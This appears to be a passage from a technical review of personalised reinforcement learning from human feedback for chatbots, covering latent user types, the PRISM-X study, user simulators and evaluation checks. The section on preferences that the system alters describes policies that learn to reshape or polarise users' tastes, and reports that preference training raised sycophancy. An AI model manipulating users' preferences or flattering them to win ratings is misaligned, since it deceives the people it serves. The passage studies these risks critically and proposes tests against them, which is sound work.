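Theory offers two partial replacements for S. The first, from Chen and colleagues, is the rank of the transition probabilities, combined with a measure of the size of the model class. The rank is small if a few underlying patterns explain how conversations develop. The second, described in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey of sample complexity, is the number of underlying states in problems where there are only a few and each observation can come from only one of them. Such a state could reduce a long chat to, say,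 "the user has asked for a recipe and named the ingredients", but it can't reveal the user's type, because a user of any type may write "thanks".

Neither option removes A, but a developer can reduce it by letting the policy choose among a few kinds of response and leaving the wording to the language model. Puech and colleagues' tutor does this with six teaching styles.

The dependence on M, δ and H doesn't rely on counting states and is more informative. For learning, it favours a short list of types, because each additional type adds 2 to the exponent in the general upper bounds. For recognition, a developer can use the threshold to calculate how different the types must be, given the length of users' actual conversations. The table again leaves out the constant and uses ε = 0.05.

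| Number of types | δ needed for 8 turns | δ needed for 24 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

PB-GRPO's simulated dialogues last at most eight turns, and the tutoring sessions of Puech and colleagues have 24 questions. With only eight turns, a chatbot can recognise strong preferences but will often misjudge mild ones. Before deployment, the developer can use the fitted types to estimate δ for each possible question, and drop types that the chatbot could not tell apart in the turns available.

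Treating hard-to-distinguish types as one often loses little reward. If one type picks short answers with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45, it takes about 270 choices to tell them apart with 95% accuracy. But a chatbot that gives everyone short answers loses only 0.1 in reward per answer with half of the users, and nothing with the rest. When the system learns about a user from the same choices that determine the reward, confusing the types that are hardest to tell apart loses the least reward.

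This reassurance doesn't hold if the system learns from replies instead. Two users may both write "thanks" after a piece of medical advice that suits only one of them. Their replies then have a small δ even though their rewards differ greatly. More conversations with other users don't help tell these two apart. The system needs to ask a question they would answer differently, or to have more turns with each of them, for example by treating a returning user's whole history as one episode.

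## Checking the assumptions against real users

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users whose tastes the experimenters had programmed, so the model's assumptions held by design. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised RLHF on real users. Two years after the PRISM dataset was collected, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after DPO training on all participants' pooled feedback from PRISM. The third learned from the same feedback with P-RLHF, which gives each participant a learned embedding. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

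| Chatbot | Chosen after the first response | Average rating compared with the ordinary model, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled feedback | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group of people, and the personal embeddings added only 1.5 points. After full conversations, participants ranked the personalised chatbot first slightly more often than the pooled one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps people's tastes differ less than simulations assume, or the roughly 45 ratings per person in PRISM were too few. One of the model's assumptions may also be false.

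### Types that change

In a latent MDP, the user's type stays fixed throughout an episode. If a real user's type changes partway through, the evidence from before the change misleads the system. In the running example, after the user picks the short answer five times in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of type 1. If the user then starts to prefer long answers, five picks of the long answer only bring the odds back to even.

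A simple repair is to let the type switch with a small probability h before each turn:

b ← (1 − h) · b + h · (1 − b)

With h = 0.05, five short picks raise the belief to 0.98, and two long picks then lower it to 0.43. The system recovers much faster and is only slightly less certain about users who never change. The model is then a general POMDP.

People's general preferences about chatbots seem to last. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people may readily agree with their own words, and their choices may change even if their stated preferences don't.

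Other hidden variables change within a conversation. In Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, the hidden variable is how ready a counselling client is to change a habit. Their system, PUMA, distinguishes clients who are not considering a change, considering one, or preparing for one. Its model has two parts:

P(o_t, s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) = P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) · P(o_t | s_t)

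The first part predicts how the counsellor's last action a_{t−1} moves the client's state s, and the second predicts what a client in that state will say. If the state never moved, this would be a latent MDP. After each message, PUMA combines its prediction of the new state with the evidence in the message. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy:

G(a) = E[entropy of the belief after the reply] + E[−log p_pref(reply)]

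The first term favours actions that reveal the user's state, and the second favours actions likely to get the replies the designer wants. Suppose p_pref is 0.9 for a satisfied reply and 0.1 for a complaint, and the belief in the running example is 0.5. A short answer satisfies half of the users and moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2, so G = 0.50 + 1.20 = 1.70. A medium answer that satisfies 55% of each type leaves the belief at 0.5, so G = 0.69 + 1.09 = 1.79 to within rounding. The system gives the short answer, which has the lower G, because the information gained outweighs the slightly lower chance of satisfaction.

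PUMA brought 75.9% of simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative using the same language model. Removing any one of the belief, the predictions of future states or the free-energy rule reduced this to 62.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 29 clients, so each component made a difference of about four clients. PUMA identified the current stage correctly 68.9% of the time, little better than a long prompt at 66.7%. The simulated clients moved through the same stages that PUMA assumes, which probably helped it. A language-model judge scored PUMA's counselling at 4.37 and human counsellors' at 3.85, but the judge belonged to the same model family as PUMA.

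In *PAMDP*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also let the user's profile change during the interaction and treat it as the unobserved part of a POMDP. They train the assistant by reinforcement learning with two critics, networks that estimate the value of its behaviour. Each action is a point in a continuous space that represents what to say, which avoids treating every possible sentence as a separate action. They tested the method on existing datasets and with a simulator.

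Kausik and colleagues' framework, partially observed reward-states, applies when someone's mood or confidence changes as they read. At each step, the person's internal state u depends on everything that has happened so far, including earlier internal states. The reward r(s, u, a) depends on u, and the person gives feedback at p of the H steps. The system can never learn the exact dynamics of u because it never observes u. Kausik and colleagues prove that it can still compute a policy's expected reward if it knows how likely each internal state is after each visible history.

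Treating every visible history as a separate state would make the regret bound grow exponentially with H. Their algorithms instead have regret over T episodes of order

(poly(H, S, A) + p · √(d_E · d_C)) · √T

where poly is a polynomial, and d_E and d_C measure how complex the possible reward functions are. But this framework does not personalise by itself. Its policies use the visible states and past actions and ignore feedback from earlier in the same episode, and the transitions don't depend on u. The system learns how people's internal states usually respond, without working out which kind of user it is serving.

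To test whether types stay fixed, a developer can compare how well a returning user's old and recent labels predict their current choices. If last week's labels predict better than the same number from last year, the user's tastes have drifted. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) provides simulated data where the time of each change is known. Its 250 simulated people each have 10 to 14 sessions, with planned events that make an established preference uncertain or revise it.

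### Preferences that the system alters

PUMA tries to change the client's hidden state because that is the purpose of the counselling. Most products have no mandate to change their users. A latent MDP can't represent such changes because no action in it affects the user's type, but reinforcement learning on real users can still exploit them.

Suppose a short answer satisfies a user with probability 0.6 and a long one with probability 0.4. After five long answers in a row, the user gets used to the detail, and long answers then satisfy them with probability 0.9. Over 20 turns, short answers satisfy the user 12 times on average, and long ones 2 + 13.5 = 15.5 times. A system that maximised total satisfaction would therefore change the user's taste in any conversation of at least nine turns. A system that optimised each answer separately would keep giving short answers, because each of the first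 five long answers is less likely to satisfy the user. If the developer measured the user's preferences after the change, they would find that the user likes long answers.

Recommender systems are the best-known example. Sparr's (2022) thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple learning algorithm came to tamper with users' political preferences, though nobody had told it to polarise them. The simulation assumed that seeing opposing views can make people more polarised, an effect that an earlier study had found on social media. Sparr considers designers who manipulate users deliberately, and trains recommenders with rewards for shifting opinions in a chosen direction. This work shows that the incentive exists under the assumed psychology, but Sparr doesn't argue that recommenders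 already manipulate people this way.

Chatbots can also push users towards a type, as some CURIO policies did with simulated students. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's preferences raised the chatbots' sycophancy by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and their tendency to act like a friend by 0.6. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Ratings collected straight after a conversation therefore reward behaviour that people might not endorse later, although these results don't show that the chatbots changed anybody's preferences.

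One precaution is to judge the system by preferences that users expressed before they started using it. Another is to limit how far ahead the policy plans, although this also removes the incentive to ask useful questions. To test whether the system changes users' tastes, the developer can randomly assign new users to the personalised or the pooled chatbot, then ask both groups to make the same comparisons a few weeks later. If the groups answer differently, the choice of chatbot has changed their preferences. Logs alone are not enough to establish this, because tastes also change for other reasons.

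### Choices that don't fit the noise model

Participants in *PRISM-X* rated four conversations and also ranked them in the same sitting. Their ratings and rankings gave the same order for about 78% of pairs and the same favourite 69% of the time. Inconsistency of this size is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, which allows a person's choices to vary. If the errors in the ratings and rankings were independent, each would match the person's underlying preference on about 88% of pairs.

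A stricter test uses the fact that reward gaps add up. If users of one type prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, so these users should prefer A to C 88% of the time. A frequency of 75% would mean the model is wrong for them. The developer has to run this test within a type, because a mixture of types can fail it even if every user follows the Bradley–Terry model.

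Users' habits can look like preferences. In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.45. Some people may want the extra detail, while others may take length as a sign of quality. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled chatbot lost more of its advantage than the personalised one, which suggests that the personal embeddings captured something besides length. Response order can also mislead, because an indifferent user who picks the first response 60% of the time will seem to like short answers if the short answer always comes first. Randomising the order prevents this, and adding a constant for the first position to the choice model measures the effect.

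People also make slips. A common repair assumes that with probability λ the user picks at random:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) · σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

With λ = 0.1, a single choice can multiply the odds of one user type against another by at most 0.95/0.05 = 19, so one mistaken choice can't outweigh a long history of consistent choices.

Users' behaviour is a poor substitute for their explicit choices. Signals such as how much participants wrote to each chatbot matched their explicit judgement of which of the four was best only 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

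The model also assumes that users answer honestly. *PRISM-X* paid participants by the hour, so they had little reason to misreport, but personalisation can give users one. Suppose the system uses partial pooling and counts the population average as 20 evenly split labels. A user who wants short answers 60% of the time and picks them in six of ten comparisons gets an estimate of (6 + 10)/(10 + 20) = 0.53. To get 0.60, the user has to exaggerate by picking short answers eight times. Developers can look for this exaggeration by comparing choices that affect later answers with choices that users know will not.

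### Users unlike the training population

The belief about a new user's type starts from the mixing weights of the training population, and the fitted types describe only people in that population. PRISM is unusually diverse, but Kirk and colleagues note that it leans towards white, Western and English-speaking participants. Their experiment also didn't test new users, because every participant had contributed to the training data. P-RLHF gives users outside its training data a generic embedding. PLUS, which writes summaries of users, did worse than a pooled model on new PRISM participants.

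Sparse data makes the problem worse. According to *PEARL* (2026), which studies how to forget outdated preferences when only some tastes have changed, PRISM is the only public dataset that combines lasting user identifiers, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several responses per prompt. But *PEARL* required four responses with clearly different ratings, which left only 5,011 of PRISM's 27,151 interactions, about three per participant. *Drift* (2025) points out that no PRISM user contributes more than 50 items, too few to build a reliable reward model of one person. *EXACT* (2026) tried separate reward models for ten PRISM users with about 20 comparisons each. Accuracy was 54.8%, 58.9% and 49.6% with three language models. Even if all 200 comparisons had been used as test data, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so these results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

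Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, prepare the model for new users during training. Like LoRe, their method gives each user a weighted sum of shared reward components. Training repeats two steps:

1. For each user in a batch, start from shared weights w₀ and take a few gradient steps on a small part of that user's labels.
2. Test the adapted weights on the user's other labels, then change w₀ and the components so that the adapted weights would have predicted better.

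In the running example, w₀ = 0 is a good starting point. If a user picks the short answer three times, one gradient step of size 1 moves the weight to 3 · 0.5 = 1.5, close to type 1's true advantage of 1.39. If the user picks the long answer three times, the step moves the weight to −1.5.

Cai and colleagues also give more weight in the second step to users whose choices the model predicts badly, so that the majority doesn't dominate. This helps people with unusual tastes, but it may also favour careless annotators, whose choices no model can predict. Checking whether users give the same answer when a question is repeated helps tell the two groups apart.

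A developer can test whether the training population represents new users by holding out whole users from training or, for a stricter test, a whole country or age group. If accuracy falls much more for the excluded group than for other new users, the training population doesn't represent that group.

### Simulated users and real ones

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from the person's demographics and self-described values and preferences. In one version, the simulated user held its own conversations with the four chatbots. In the other, it read the real participant's conversations and ranked them. The table compares the simulated users' rankings with the real participants' rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

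| Prediction of a participant's ranking | Kendall's τ | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

Averaged over all participants, the simulated rankings matched the real ones almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Simulators can therefore identify which chatbot is better on average, but personalisation depends on predicting individuals. In one version, even the averages were wrong on the most relevant comparison, as the simulated users preferred the pooled chatbot to the personalised one.

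Simulated users also talk differently from real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people and gave more information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, people objected, but the models tried something else without complaint. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

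In a search task, *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. Instructions to be brief changed the length, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated users from real ones. Long, explicit messages make the user types in a latent MDP easier to separate, so a system that recognises a simulated user's type in five turns may need many more with a real person.

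Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. Training with a language model told to play a user didn't help, since people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. Training with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised this to 58%. The study was about general helpfulness, so it doesn't show that such a simulator reproduces differences between individuals.

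Fine-tuned simulators did badly on Zhou and colleagues' index, where UserLM-8B, which also learned from real users' messages, scored only 62.0. The two studies differ in simulator size and task, with customer service in one and open conversation in the other, so a simulator may suit one purpose and not another. *SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when comparing assistants. This fits the good average results in *PRISM-X* but doesn't answer the objection about individuals.

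Before paying for a human study, a developer can test an assistant with a simulator it was not trained with. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-playing models. The final test still needs real people, each of whom should judge a chatbot personalised to them.

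### Finding preferences when users cooperate

Some failures remain even when the assumptions hold. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested assistants on simulated users with fixed preferences who answered every question truthfully. The benchmark has three tasks:

- In 20 Questions, the assistant has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an object.
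- In personalised question answering, it has up to ten turns to discover between one and three preferences that matter for the answer, such as avoiding spicy food when asking for restaurants.
- In personalised summarisation, it has up to ten turns to discover three preferences about how to summarise a text.

Tsaknakis and colleagues summarise the success rates as 32% to 98%, although some of their detailed results were lower. Success varied greatly by subject; with three hidden preferences, all the assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20 to 50% on shopping. More preferences generally meant lower success and longer conversations.

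These rates overstate the assistants' ability in one respect. The assistant attempts the task after every turn, and the conversation ends in success as soon as a judge, which a real assistant would not have, finds that the attempt meets every preference. If a generic attempt had a 10% chance of doing so and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time.

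The simulated users volunteered no information in the main tests. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let them comment on draft summaries, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 80% to 100% on news articles and from 64% to 100% on patents. The assistants could therefore follow preferences once they knew them. In question answering, however, the most common errors were forgetting a preference later in the conversation and applying it only partly, so a policy can fail to act on a correct belief about the user.

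The four assistants in the benchmark, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the success rates are out of date. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) covers newer models, but it measures how satisfied an automatic evaluator predicts a particular user will be. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro formed the strongest group, ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can do well on this test by giving generally good answers, without learning anything about the user.

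### Judging a personalised system

To test whether personalisation works, a developer should first compare the personalised reward model with a pooled one on held-out users, using the same model size and training data for both. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses one suitable test set, the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, which covers 720 users.

The next check is to give the system another user's history while keeping the prompts and responses the same. If accuracy doesn't fall, the system isn't using information about the individual. This check detects both posterior collapse and a model that has only learned which answers suit which prompts. In a variant of the running example, 70% of users are type 1, and the system predicts a user's next choice from three earlier ones.

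| What the system uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 74% |
| Another user's history | 54% |
| The pooled model, no history | 62% |

Swapping users' histories lowers accuracy by 20 points, which shows that the history matters. Personalisation gains only 12 points over the pooled model, and this gain measures how much the history helps. The other 8 points of the drop come from the model confidently predicting the wrong person's preferences.

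*UPSHIFT*, which personalises a language model by shifting its internal activations, includes a test of this kind. Averaged over five simulated users, a user's own shift scored between 32 and 105 Elo points higher than other users' shifts, depending on the language model and the settings. On the Elo rating scale, these gaps correspond to winning 55 to 65% of comparisons. The best version was about 240 to 250 points ahead of the unmodified model. The two sets of ratings aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that any user's shift would have produced much of the improvement.

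Accuracy should also rise with the number of labels from each user. In the original running example, it is 50% with no labels, 68% with one, 74% with three and 77% with five, and it can't exceed 80%. If accuracy is higher than the pooled model's but doesn't rise with more labels, this suggests that the gain comes from something other than the user's labels, such as better shared components. If accuracy is still rising at the largest number tested, more labels would help. The labels should be collected before the choices they are used to predict, as they would be in a deployed system.

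Average accuracy can rise even when a small group is harmed. If 90% of users gain five points and 10% lose ten, the average rises by 3.5 points. The developer should therefore report accuracy for the worst-served group, considering groups defined by users' choices as well as by demographics. When groups are small, one of them will look bad by chance. If 20 groups all have a true accuracy of 65% and supply 50 test comparisons each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 52% on average. To avoid this, the developer can use half of the data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. The developer can also average each user's results before averaging across users, so that heavy users don't dominate. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* does this, and also reports the share of turns that are likely to leave a user dissatisfied.

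The last check is whether the beliefs are calibrated. The developer can't observe a real user's type, so they have to test the choices the belief predicts. Suppose the fitted probabilities of picking the short answer are 0.9 and 0.1 for the two types, when the true ones are 0.8 and 0.2. After two short picks, the system predicts an 89% chance of another, but users pick the short answer only 76% of the time. The developer can detect this overconfidence by grouping predictions by probability and comparing each group with what users chose. Overconfidence matters most when the system uses its belief to decide whether to ask another question.

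### Could the personalisation be chance?

A system that learns while it interacts can seem to have personalised when its apparent success is due to chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) developed a test for this using HeartSteps, a trial of a mobile app that encourages physical activity. Five times a day, the app's algorithm decided whether to send each of 91 users a suggestion. It estimated the advantage of sending one and used Thompson sampling, so its decisions were partly random.

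Some users' graphs looked like clear cases of personalisation, but lasting patterns like these can also arise by chance. For one user, the estimated advantage stayed above zero after the first few days, as if the algorithm had learned that suggestions always helped. For another, it was mostly positive when the user's recent step counts were steady and mostly negative when they varied. The algorithm's estimates affect its actions, which determine the data behind its next estimates, so the effect of a chance result early on can persist.

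The test has three steps:

1. Define a score for the pattern, such as how consistently the estimated advantage stays above zero, and count the users whose score passes a threshold.
2. Build a simulation in which the pattern has no real cause, and run the same algorithm on it many times. To test whether suggestions always help a user, the simulated suggestions should have no effect. To test whether steadiness matters, they can have an effect, but it should be the same for steady and variable step counts.
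3. Compare the real scores with the simulated ones. If the simulations often produce scores as high, the pattern may be chance.

Researchers can make the comparison across the whole study, by counting the users who show the pattern, to test whether the algorithm personalises at all. They can also make it for one user at a time, to test whether the algorithm personalised for that person.

A simplified version of the running example shows why the first comparison is necessary. Suppose a developer counts a user's taste as found if the user picks the same length at least eight times out of ten. An indifferent user does this with probability 0.11, so about ten out of 91 indifferent users would pass. Finding 12 such users would therefore be no evidence of personalisation, but 30 would be very hard to explain by chance. If the system adapts its questions or answers, this calculation no longer works,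 and the developer has to rerun the system itself.

For a personalised chatbot, the natural test is to simulate users who all share the same preferences, by drawing their choices from the pooled reward model. The developer runs the complete system on these simulated users, including its choice of questions, and records how much their fitted types or vectors differ. If only three of 1,000 runs produce differences as large as those among real users, chance is unlikely to explain the real differences.

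If the pooled model simulates choices that are less noisy than real ones, the simulated chance differences will be too small and the test will detect personalisation where there is none. Ghosh and colleagues restrict their method to algorithms that act partly at random, and it tests only whether this randomness could have produced the pattern. A system can pass because it has learned a real difference between users and still serve them no better than a pooled model would.
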